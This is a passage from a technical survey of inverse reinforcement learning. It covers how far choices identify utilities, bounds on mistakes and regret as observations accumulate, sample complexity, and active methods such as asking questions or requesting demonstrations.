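Skalse and colleagues show that anything calculated from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so better analysis can't solve this problem. Help from the chooser may not solve it either. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a machine act together, and the person can deliberately clear up the machine's uncertainty. The reward is still unidentifiable if there is only one environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

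These differences need not matter for imitation in the same environment, because optimizing any reward that makes only the observed policy optimal will reproduce that policy. Predicting behaviour after the environment changes is harder. Cao and colleagues compare this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that patterns in people's behaviour under one government policy may not persist under another, because people adapt their decisions to the new rules.

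### Known rewards, unknown attitude to risk

Lazzati and Metelli study these limits in a setting close to the original decision-tree method. They assume that the observer knows the rewards, which could be amounts of money, but not how the chooser feels about risk. The chooser maximises

$$E\Big[U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big)\Big]$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, between 0 and 1, and $H$ is the number of steps. The unknown function $U$ gives the utility of each possible total. It is continuous and strictly increasing, with $U(0) = 0$ and $U(H) = H$, which fixes the scale and excludes the trivial vector. A straight line means that the chooser cares only about the average total, as in ordinary IRL. A curve that flattens out means that they avoid risk, and one that gets steeper means that they seek it. If nothing is left to chance, the shape of $U$ doesn't matter, because every increasing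 function ranks the totals in the same order.

Each possible total corresponds to an outcome in a decision tree, and its utility is one unknown number. Let $\eta_E(G)$ be the probability that the chooser finishes with total $G$, and $\eta_\pi(G)$ the probability under some other policy $\pi$. Then

$$\sum_G \big(\eta_E(G) - \eta_\pi(G)\big)\,U(G) \ \ge\ 0$$

This is the same kind of linear inequality that Chajewska and colleagues derived. The feasible set contains every permitted $U$ that satisfies the inequality for all policies.

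In an example with two steps, the chooser takes an option that leads to totals of 1, 1.5 and 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. They reject one that leads to 1 and 1.5 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Since $U(2) = 2$, the inequality simplifies to

$$U(1.5) \ \le\ \tfrac23\big(1 + U(1)\big)$$

This leaves a third of the possible pairs of values for $U(1)$ and $U(1.5)$. It rules out a straight-line utility function, because the rejected option has the higher average total, 1.4 against 1.35.

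A chooser's behaviour can depend on how much they have already collected. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Many people would take the €50 if they had earned nothing so far, but might gamble if they already had €1,000. Ordinary IRL assumes that only the current state matters. In one problem, the best policy that ignores past rewards yields 0.5 units of utility less than the best policy overall.

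#### Failed transfer

Lazzati and Metelli prove with small examples that utilities in the same feasible set can lead to very different conclusions about new problems. In one example, the chooser prefers an equal chance of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to a coin toss between 0.25 and 0.75. With $U(0) = 0$, this implies only that $U(1) \ge U(0.25) + U(0.75)$. If $U(0.25) = 0.01$ and $U(1) = 1.99$, then $U(0.75)$ could be 0.02 or 0.99. If the transition probabilities then change so that the coin toss becomes a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of 0, it is worth 0.597. The option the chooser took before is worth 0.505 if $U(0.75)$ is 0.02 and about 0.748 if it is 0.99, so the observer can't predict which option the chooser will take.

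A change in the rewards can have the same effect, and there the two utilities differ by only 0.1, at a single total.

Imitation based on an inferred utility can go wrong even if nothing changes. Suppose the chooser takes a certain total of 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One feasible utility, with $U(0.5) = 0.1$ and $U(1) \approx 1.11$, makes the two options equally good, so an imitator who used it might well gamble. But the chooser's real utilities could be $U(0.5) = 1.099$ and $U(1) = 1.1$, in which case gambling would lower their expected utility by 1. Copying the chooser's actions directly would avoid this error. In another example, two feasible utilities have the same best policy but give values that differ by 1 for another policy, so they can't both be used to judge how good that policy is.

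Observing the same chooser in every possible environment would identify $U$ exactly. The proof uses gambles whose odds vary until the chooser is indifferent. The observer finds $U(1)$ from three comparisons: 1.5 against a gamble between 1 and $H$, 1 against a gamble between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0.5 against a gamble between 0 and 1. Three are needed because both results of a gamble share the same first reward, which rules out a direct gamble between totals of 0 and $H$. The three points of indifference give three equations with three unknowns, and one more gamble then gives the utility of any other total. This is possible only in principle, because it requires an unlimited supply of environments and a chooser who reveals every tie.

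#### Two algorithms

With limited data, the observer has to accept utilities that almost fit. Lazzati and Metelli measure a utility's misfit as the expected utility the chooser would be giving up if that utility were really theirs, summed over all the environments.

Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests whether a proposed utility fits. It estimates the transition probabilities from samples and the distribution of total rewards from the chooser's runs. It calculates the best achievable expected utility by working backwards from the last step, keeping track of the state and the reward collected so far. If the chooser's shortfall from this best value is below a threshold, CATY-UL accepts the utility. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the algorithm rounds rewards to a grid. Given enough data, it is correct with high probability except for utilities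 whose shortfall is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires about four times as many of the chooser's runs when testing a single utility, and about sixteen times as many under the guarantee for testing many utilities together.

TRACTOR-UL searches for one utility that fits. It starts from a guess, finds the best policy for that guess and compares the resulting distribution of totals with the chooser's. It lowers the utility of totals the policy reaches more often than the chooser does, and raises the utility of those the policy reaches less often. It then moves to the nearest function that is increasing and not too steep, and repeats the process. It returns the average of all the functions along the way.

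#### Fifteen participants

To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step game with four levels. At each step, players could collect the payment for their level (€0, €30, €100 or €500), collect double with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on how much money they had already collected. This counts against models in which only the current state matters, though the sample was small, the money was hypothetical, and careless answers would also produce some dependence.

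TRACTOR-UL was run on participant 10's answers with three different starting guesses. The final utilities had similar shapes but different values, as one would expect if many utilities fit the same behaviour. Very large adjustments worked best, partly because the feasible set was so big. In simulations with up to 1,000 states, adding states and actions didn't increase the number of rounds the algorithm needed, but adding environments did.

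Finally, they used CATY-UL to compare four utilities for each participant. One of them came from the participant's own answers to eight questions about simple gambles. The misfit is the share of the best achievable expected utility that the participant would be giving up:

| Utility | Average misfit |
|---|---|
| Square root (avoids risk) | 13% |
| The participant's own, from simple gambles | 22% |
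| Straight line (ignores risk) | 28% |
| Square (seeks risk) | 45% |

The square root did best on average, but part of its lead may come from how misfit is measured. The square root compresses the differences between large totals, so most policies lose a smaller share of the maximum. It fit participant 10 poorly, with a misfit of 25%, compared with only 2% for the utility from their own answers. For participants 4 and 11, all four utilities had a misfit of about 1% or less, so their choices in the game did not indicate whether they avoid or seek risk.

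## How fast does the feasible region shrink as observations accumulate?

The feasible region never grows as long as the observer keeps every inequality. Each new choice adds inequalities to the old ones, and a vector has to satisfy all of them, so a new choice can remove vectors from the region but can't add any. The region can grow if the observer discards old inequalities, as Hansen and colleagues did when they kept only the latest 100 observations.

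A new choice shrinks a convex region only if the boundary of the new inequality passes through it. To see why, suppose the choice rules out some vector $u$ in the region. The chooser's real utility vector $u^*$ satisfies the new inequality and $u$ doesn't, so somewhere on the straight line between them is a point at which the two options are worth exactly the same. That point is on the boundary. It is also in the old region, because the region is convex and contains both ends of the line. (When hidden choices have left a union of separate pieces, a new choice can remove a whole piece without its boundary touching any of them.)

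If the boundary misses the region, every vector in the region gives the same option the higher utility, so the observer could have predicted the choice and learns nothing from seeing it. In the job-and-course example, the region for the chooser who applies and takes job Y is a trapezium of area 0.225. Since $y$ is greater than $x$ throughout the trapezium, watching them also take job Y over job X adds nothing, and neither does watching them repeat their original choices.

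Suppose they next choose between job X and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The boundary $x = 0.4$ does cross the trapezium. If they gamble, the area falls only to 0.192, but if they take job X, it falls to 0.033. If the observer considers every point in the region equally likely, the share that remains after a choice equals the probability the observer gave to that choice, so the less expected choice removes more. With probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the region keeps on average $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of its size, which is never less than half.

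### One unknown utility

The rate is easiest to work out when the observer is interested only in $y$, the utility of job Y. Suppose the chooser repeatedly picks between job Y and gambles with random odds. Each gamble gives the best outcome with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise, and $\lambda$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Taking job Y shows that $y \ge \lambda$, and gambling shows that $y \le \lambda$. After $n$ choices, $y$ lies in an interval between the best gamble refused and the worst gamble accepted. If $y$ was also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected width of the interval is

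$$\frac{2}{n+2}$$

The proof uses the fact that the width is the probability that the next gamble lands inside the interval. The utility $y$, the $n$ old gambles and the next gamble are $n+2$ random points on a line, and the next gamble lands in the interval exactly when it is next to $y$ in the ordering. There are $(n+2)(n+1)/2$ pairs of points, all equally likely to be neighbours, and $n+1$ of them are, so the probability is $2/(n+2)$.

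The interval has an expected width of 1/6 after ten choices and 0.02 after 98. Halving the expected width requires roughly doubling the number of choices. Most choices don't narrow the interval. Adding up the chances that each choice falls inside the current interval gives an average of about 8 that narrow it in the first 100, and about 13 in the first 1,000. An observer who could set the odds would halve the interval with each choice.

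### Measuring what remains

With several unknowns, the observer has to choose how to measure the region's size. Volume is the obvious measure when the utilities have a fixed scale. Feature weights often have no fixed scale, and the region is then a cone with infinite volume. The observer can instead measure the share of the unit sphere's surface that the cone covers. For two weights, this amounts to measuring an angle, such as the 21-degree wedge in Brown and Niekum's grid world.

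The region's width in a given direction is more informative about a particular utility. In the trapezium, $x$ can be anything from 0 to 0.6 and $y$ from 0.5 to 1. An observer who will act on the chooser's behalf may care more about the worst-case loss, which is the most expected utility the chooser could lose if the observer acted on the wrong vector from the region. This loss depends on the decision. In the original tree, the same strategy is best for every vector in the trapezium, so the loss is zero. In the choice between job X and the 40% gamble, wrongly taking the job could lose the chooser up to 0.4, and wrongly gambling up to 0.2.

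These measures can give very different results. Suppose the chooser goes through the tree twice, applying once and accepting job X once, and takes job Y after the course. The first decisions from the two passes together imply $x = 0.6y$, so the trapezium shrinks to a line segment, which has zero area, but $y$ can still be anything from 0.5 to 1.

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum point out a problem with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations to minimize the feasible region's volume. If a demonstrator shows two equally good actions in the same state, the weights must satisfy an equation, so the volume drops to zero and the method stops. With $k$ weights, that one equation can still leave $k-1$ dimensions of uncertainty.

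They also object that the volume is hard to compute. Calculating it exactly is *#P-hard*, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Cakmak and Lopes estimate it by drawing random points from a cube and counting how many satisfy the inequalities, but this fails in high dimensions. If there are 20 weights and the observer has narrowed each to a tenth of its range, the region fills $10^{-20}$ of the cube. A computer testing a billion points a second would take about 3,000 years, on average, to find one point inside it.

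A small volume also doesn't guarantee a small loss. Brown and Niekum define the loss from acting on the weights $\hat w$ when the real ones are $w^*$ as

$$w^* \cdot \big(\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ are the best policies for the two sets of weights and $\mu$ gives their feature expectations. A target volume that keeps this loss low in one problem may be far too large in another, or so small that the method never reaches it.

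### Do random choices shrink the region exponentially?

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a theorem that seems to contradict the slow rate above. Their method, D-REX, ranks runs of behaviour from better to worse, and each ranked pair gives one half-space of feature weights. According to the theorem, removing a share $q$ of the wrong weight vectors takes

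$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$$

random half-spaces. Seven would therefore be enough to remove 99%.

The proof treats the candidate vectors as a finite list. It reasonably assumes that almost all of them are wrong, that there are very many half-spaces, and that each half-space rules out half of the list. But it also assumes that every later half-space rules out half of the remaining candidates, as if these were as easy to eliminate as the original ones. They are harder to eliminate because they are mostly close to the true vector, and few half-spaces separate them from it.

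Suppose there are two weights, and $k$ boundary lines pass through the origin in random directions. If the observer learns which side of each line the real weights are on, the wedge that contains them covers exactly $1/(k+1)$ of all directions in expectation. This is a half for one line, as in the theorem, but a third for two lines, where repeated halving would give a quarter. Removing 99% of directions in expectation therefore takes 99 half-spaces, compared with about seven if each one halved the region.

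More weights postpone the slowdown. A set of $k$ boundaries through the origin divides the space of $d$ weights into at most

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{k-1}{i}$$

cells. This equals $2^k$ as long as $k$ is no more than $d$, so halving is about right for the first $d$ observations. After that the number of cells grows only like $k^{d-1}$. For ten weights and 100 boundaries it is about 4 trillion, compared with the $10^{30}$ that repeated halving would need. If all directions are equally likely, the expected share left can't be less than one divided by the number of cells. The theorem is therefore a fair description of the first few random observations in a problem with many features, and far too optimistic about the rest.

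Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, give what is in effect the many-dimensional counterpart of $2/(n+2)$. Their chooser faces situations drawn at random and always takes the best option. The observer picks a vector from the feasible region by minimising some convex function and uses it to predict the next choice. Once $n$ is larger than $2(d + \ln(1/\beta))$, the chance of a wrong prediction is, with probability at least $1-\beta$, no more than

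$$\frac{2}{n}\Big(d + \ln\frac1\beta\Big)$$

With ten unknowns and 1,000 choices, the observer can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 2.6%.

In this version of the result, a prediction counts as correct if the chooser's option is among the best according to the observer's vector, so a vector that rates every option equally would never be wrong. Fatemi and colleagues prove the same bound with ties counted as errors, for a vector well inside the region. They also show that no method can improve on the rate $d/n$ in general by more than a constant factor.

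### Mistakes instead of volume

A predictable choice doesn't shrink the feasible region, but it doesn't cause a prediction error either. We can therefore guarantee good predictions without guaranteeing that the region becomes small.

The argument rests on a theorem about the *centroid*, the region's centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region in $d$ dimensions leaves at least

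$$\Big(\frac{d}{d+1}\Big)^d$$

of the volume on each side. This is 4/9 in two dimensions and more than $1/e$, or about 37%, in any number. The centroid of the trapezium is at about $(0.233,\ 0.778)$. If the chooser picks between job X and a gamble with a 23.3% chance of the best outcome, the boundary passes through it and splits the area into 52% and 48%.

Suppose the observer always predicts choices from the centroid of the feasible region. If the chooser takes a different option, the centroid either violates the new inequality or lies on its boundary. In both cases, the inequality removes at least 37% of the region. This bound holds for every wrong prediction, regardless of the situation or who selected that situation.

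Amin, Jiang and Singh use a version of this argument in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A machine acts for a person in one task after another. Each task has its own known rewards, such as a reward for parking a car. The person also has unknown rewards that apply to every task, such as a reward for courtesy to other drivers. If the machine's policy loses more than $\varepsilon$ by the person's standards, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates a better policy.

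Instead of the exact region, the machine keeps an ellipsoid that contains it:

1. The machine acts on the rewards at the ellipsoid's centre.
2. After a mistake, it cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and keeps the half that agrees with the demonstration.
3. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains that half and starts again from the new centre.

Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards. The volume can't fall forever, because a cut never removes rewards that are all within $\varepsilon/2$ of the real ones. If each unknown reward starts between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is therefore at most

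$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

For ten unknown rewards and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes. Using the exact region and its centroid instead of an ellipsoid lowers it to about 80, because each mistake then removes at least 37% of the volume rather than at least 4%. However, the centroid of a region with many sides is much harder to compute than the centre of an ellipsoid.

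Some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable if the machine can't choose the tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh describe an opponent who asks about one unknown reward at a time and always sets the task so that the machine has a 50% chance of answering wrongly. One pass through all $d$ rewards causes about $d/2$ mistakes and halves the range of possible values for each, so the machine makes a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ before it reaches a precision of $\varepsilon$.

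The upper bound on mistakes holds even if the machine never learns what the person wants. If the same task keeps recurring, the machine can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, while the region stays the same size. The bound is much weaker if the person demonstrates single runs instead of complete policies. The machine then has to average over a batch of mistakes before each cut to the region, and the bound becomes proportional to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

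### Total loss

Counting only mistakes larger than $\varepsilon$ leaves out the smaller ones, which may continue indefinitely. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the observer always predicts using the midpoint of the interval. The chance of a wrong prediction after $n$ choices is $1/(2(n+2))$. The expected number of mistakes is about two in the first 100 choices and seven in the first million, and it grows without limit.

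But the mistakes also become smaller, because the observer chooses wrongly only when the gamble is nearly as good as job Y. The expected loss on the next choice is $1/(4(n+2)(n+3))$ of the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. If the observer acts for this chooser forever, the expected losses add up to just 1/8 of that difference.

The same is possible with any number of features and any sequence of situations. In *online inverse linear optimisation*, each round starts with a set of options, each described by $d$ features. The observer recommends one and then sees which one the chooser prefers. The *regret* is the sum of the losses from these recommendations, measured by the chooser's standards. By the usual convention, the weights and options are vectors of length at most 1, so a single recommendation can lose at most 2.

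Some early methods recommended options from the centre of a feasible region, using the centroid or the centre of the smallest enclosing ball. Their regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. However, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) points out that these methods have to store more and more inequalities, so each round takes longer than the last.

Algorithms for this problem improved rapidly in autumn 2026. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm whose total regret is at most proportional to $d$, however many rounds there are. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced this to the order of $\sqrt d$, but with a randomised algorithm that could be extremely slow. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse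 Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same order with a deterministic algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

| | Limit on total regret | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | $12\sqrt3\,d$ | about 2,080 |
| Sakaue (on average) | $2^{21}\sqrt d$ | about 21 million |
| Gupta and colleagues | $12.75\sqrt d$ | about 128 |
| Unavoidable in the worst case | $\sqrt d$ | 10 |

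The result in the last row has a short proof. Let each of the $d$ weights be $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, decided by a separate coin toss. In each of the first $d$ rounds, the choice is between one unit and minus one unit of a new feature. Earlier choices give no information about this feature's weight, so the observer is wrong half the time on average and loses $2/\sqrt d$ when wrong. The expected total loss over the $d$ rounds is therefore $\sqrt d$.

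Gupta and colleagues' algorithm keeps one guess at the weights instead of a feasible region, along with a record of the directions in which past choices have been informative. When the chooser rejects the recommendation, the algorithm moves the guess towards weights that favour the chosen option, taking shorter steps in directions it has already explored. It also deletes an entry from the record once the guess has moved far from where it was when the entry was made. Cai and colleagues never delete entries, so they have to make each one small, which introduces the extra factor of $\sqrt d$.

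How the observer uses the region can matter as much as how fast it shrinks. Fatemi and colleagues construct a problem with random situations in which every rule in a certain class of rules that pick a corner of the region has an expected regret of at least $d\ln\frac{T+1}{d+1}$ after $T$ rounds. Each wrong prediction in that problem adds at least a fixed amount to the regret, which never levels off.

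Conversely, a bound on regret does not bound the number of mistakes, and Sakaue doesn't claim such a bound. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) gets one by assuming that the best option is always better than every other option by at least some margin $\gamma$. The number of mistakes is then finite, with a bound proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. All but one of these results assume that the chooser always picks the best option or at least does no worse than the recommendation. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) allows imperfect choices, which add a term that grows with the square root of the chooser's total loss.

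### When the observer must also learn the environment

So far we have assumed that the observer knows every probability. In a Markov decision process, the observer may have to estimate both the chooser's policy and the transition probabilities from samples. The estimated feasible set can shift in any direction as data come in and may temporarily exclude the chooser's true rewards. More data bring it closer to the true feasible set but don't necessarily make it smaller.

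Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, work out how errors in the estimates affect the set. They show that a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a)$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state, as in potential shaping, and $\zeta$ is a penalty that is zero for actions the chooser takes and at least zero for the others. An error in the transition probabilities changes the middle term. An error in the policy matters only if it puts a penalty on the wrong action or leaves one out. If the chooser always takes the same action in each state, seeing that action once is enough to remove this second kind of error.

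*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the error by the *Hausdorff distance* between the true and estimated sets of feasible rewards. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore means that every reward in either set is within $\varepsilon$ of some reward in the other.

The observer in this analysis can sample any action in any state. If the transition probabilities stay the same over time, the number of samples needed in the worst case is at least of order

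$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + S\Big)$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and a probability $\delta$ of failure. If they change from step to step, $H^2$ becomes $H^3$. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, whereas halving the interval in the one-dimensional example took about twice as many choices. Sampling every action in every state equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

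The constants leave a wide gap between the bounds, though, so we know how the required number of samples grows but not how large it is in a given problem. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a 1-in-32 chance of failure, the lower bound is about 850,000 samples, while equal sampling is guaranteed to need at most 190 billion.

Even this guarantee can fail if the observer restricts the rewards. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's original version, and the chooser picks an action that leads to a good state slightly more than half the time over one that leads there exactly half the time. If the observer estimates the first probability as slightly below a half, they will conclude that the chooser prefers the bad state. The true and estimated sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the error in the probability.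 Allowing a different reward for every action and step avoids this but adds more unknowns.

Other work gives the observer less freedom. The AceIRL algorithm (2022) can only reach states by moving through the environment. It is guaranteed to succeed with on the order of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples, but for an easier target, in which the comparison starts from one reference reward in each set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding imperfect demonstrators makes the feasible set harder to estimate. If the observer has only a fixed set of recordings, some actions may never appear in them. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore replaces the feasible set with a smaller set, whose rewards are feasible whatever the missing actions do, and a larger set, whose rewards are feasible for at least one possible effect of those actions.

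## Which choices narrow the region most?

An observer who can set the odds of each gamble learns much faster than one who has to wait for informative choices to come up. Suppose that only $y$, the utility of job Y, is unknown, and that the observer always sets the chance of the best outcome at the middle of the remaining interval. Each choice halves the interval, so after $n$ choices its width is

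$$2^{-n}$$

If $y$ is 0.8, the chooser first prefers job Y to gambles with a 50% and a 75% chance of the best outcome. The chooser then prefers gambles with an 87.5% and an 81.25% chance to job Y, but prefers job Y to a gamble with a 78.125% chance. These five choices show that $y$ is between 0.781 and 0.813. Seven choices narrow the range to a width of 1/128. With random odds, it would take 254 choices to reach the same expected width.

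No other way of picking two-way choices can guarantee a narrower interval. There are only $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ answers, and the resulting intervals must together cover the whole range, so at least one has a width of $2^{-n}$ or more. Choices with more options can narrow the interval faster. Suppose the observer offers job Y, a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, and a mixture with a 1/2 chance of job Y, a 1/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/6 chance of the worst. These are worth $y$, $1/2$ and $y/2 + 1/3$. The chooser takes the coin toss if $y$ is below 1/3, job Y if it is above 2/3, and the mixture in between, so one choice cuts the interval to a third of its width.

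With several unknowns, a choice is informative if the remaining utility vectors disagree about it. If a share $p$ of the region favours one option and the rest favours the other, and every vector is equally likely, the observer can expect to gain

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is largest, at 1 bit, when the region is evenly divided. In the trapezium left by the chooser who applies for the course and takes job Y, a choice between the two jobs yields 0 bits, because every vector favours job Y. A choice between job X and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome yields 0.60 bits. Lowering the chance to 23.3%, so that the boundary passes through the centroid, raises this to 0.999 bits.

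### Clear decisions and close calls

Observers who can't set the odds depend on the chooser facing some close calls. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a chooser who makes many separate yes-or-no decisions. For example, an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one costs $c$, and failing to treat someone who is costs $1-c$. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treating has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$ and not treating has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. The doctor should therefore treat the patient exactly when

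$$q \ge c$$

Treating a patient with a 30% chance of a heart attack shows that $c$ is at most 0.3, and sending home one with a 20% chance shows that $c$ is at least 0.2. But if tests always reveal whether the patient is having a heart attack, every doctor makes the same decisions, and the observer learns nothing about $c$. In another of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a negative result from a perfectly reliable test, but people may disagree about one who has symptoms and no test result.

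To find $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to see

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to locate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula in general by more than a constant factor.

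Their result concerns the trade-off between two kinds of mistake, which matters only if mistakes are possible. Choices can reveal other trade-offs without any uncertainty. Brown and Niekum's grid world is deterministic, but the length of the detour the chooser accepts shows how much they dislike grey cells. Detours of different lengths reveal this trade-off just as gambles with different odds reveal others.

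### Asking the chooser

An uneven split of the region can be more useful than an even one when the observer only needs to know enough to make a decision. Suppose an adviser has to recommend a plan to someone facing the job-and-course tree, and considers every point in the square of utilities equally likely. On average, job X is worth 0.5 and applying for the course 0.3, so without further information the adviser would recommend job X.

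The adviser can first ask one question. Its *value of information* is the expected utility of the best recommendation after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best recommendation now. The results for four questions are:

| Question | Value of information |
|---|---|
| Is $y$ at least 0.5? | 0 |
| Is $y$ at least 0.83? | 0.008 |
| Is $x$ at least 0.5? | 0.025 |
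| Is $x$ at least 0.3? | 0.045 |

The first and third questions both divide the square in half, but the first is worthless because the adviser would recommend job X whatever the answer. The fourth divides it unevenly and is worth the most. There is a 30% chance that $x$ is below 0.3, in which case its average is 0.15, so the adviser switches to recommending the course and gains 0.15.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, turned this idea into a method for advising patients. They start with a probability distribution over utilities, learned from earlier patients, and repeat three steps:

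1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much utility the patient would lose on average by following it instead of the strategy that is really best for them. If this is below a threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information, and update the distribution.

Each question offers a sure outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, of all possible odds for the gamble, the most valuable question always uses odds at which two strategies tie. In the example, job X and applying tie at $x = 0.3$. They also show that, as one utility varies, the number of strategies that can be best is no larger than the number of points in the decision tree, so there are few enough candidate questions to check them all.

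The method looks only one question ahead, since considering every possible sequence would take too long. This can make it undervalue questions that are useful in combination. For example, asking whether $y$ is at least 0.5 is worth nothing at first. If the adviser has already learned that $x$ is below 0.3, the same question is worth 0.075, because the answer shows whether the person should take job Y or gamble after the course.

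Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the 108-outcome prenatal testing problem from the first section. They used the utilities of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, repeatedly learning the distribution from four fifths of the women and treating the rest as test patients. The ranges below cover mothers of different ages, and utilities run from 0 to 1.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
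|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest utility lost | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few questions were therefore enough for most patients, although the looser threshold occasionally led to a bad recommendation. The questions should also be fairly easy to answer. People are least reliable when the two options seem almost equally good, and the standard interview keeps changing the odds for the same outcome until it reaches that point. In this test, the odds in the first question were on average 0.41 away from the point of indifference, but by the third question the distance had fallen to 0.13. The test used recorded utilities instead of new interviews, so it doesn't show how well the method works when people answer incorrectly. People may also act differently from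 how they describe their preferences, which is one reason Laidlaw and Russell give for observing real decisions instead.

### Asking for demonstrations

In *active IRL*, the observer asks to see what the chooser would do in particular situations. Unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily informative here. If two doors lead to the same prizes, the observer can't predict which one the chooser will open, but learns nothing from finding out. A measure of information gain therefore has to subtract the unpredictability that would remain if the observer already knew the utilities:

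$$H(\text{choice}) - E_w\big[H(\text{choice} \mid w)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of unpredictability in bits used above, and $w$ is the vector of unknown weights.

Most earlier methods queried one action at a time. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use information gain to pick starting points for longer demonstrations, and test this approach in grid worlds. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the only previous method for requesting whole demonstrations could query the same uninformative state forever. The paper introduces PAC-EIG, which selects the demonstrations that help most in finding a policy that is very likely to be nearly optimal. PAC-EIG is the first active IRL method with a guarantee of this kind for imperfect demonstrators.

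The observer may also be able to change the environment, like the experimenter in Amin and Singh's procedure. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the observer picks an environment for each demonstration from a finite list. They go through the list in turn until their estimate of the reward is reliable, and then pick the most informative environment each time. After $n$ demonstrations, the error from using the inferred reward in any environment on the list is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, however long the list is. In environments not on the list, some error may be permanent. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

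### A teacher who knows the utilities

A teacher can narrow the interval with even fewer choices, because they already know where the boundary should be. If $y = 0.8$, the teacher can turn down a gamble with a 79% chance of the best outcome and accept one with an 81% chance. These two choices narrow the interval to a width of 0.02. Bisection takes six choices to narrow it that much, and random gambles take 98.

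When there are many unknowns, the teacher has to decide which demonstrations to combine. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) choose demonstrations one at a time, each time picking the one that most shrinks the remaining feasible region. They estimate the region's volume from random points. They turn their algorithm into instructions for human teachers and find in a user study that the instructions are useful.

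The previous section explained why volume is a poor guide to when the teacher can stop. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum avoid measuring it. They first work out the feasible region that a learner would have after seeing the teacher's whole policy, and then look for a small set of demonstrations that produces the same region:

1. Write down the half-spaces that the teacher's policy implies, and remove the redundant ones.
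2. Generate possible demonstrations from every starting state, and list which of the remaining half-spaces each one establishes.
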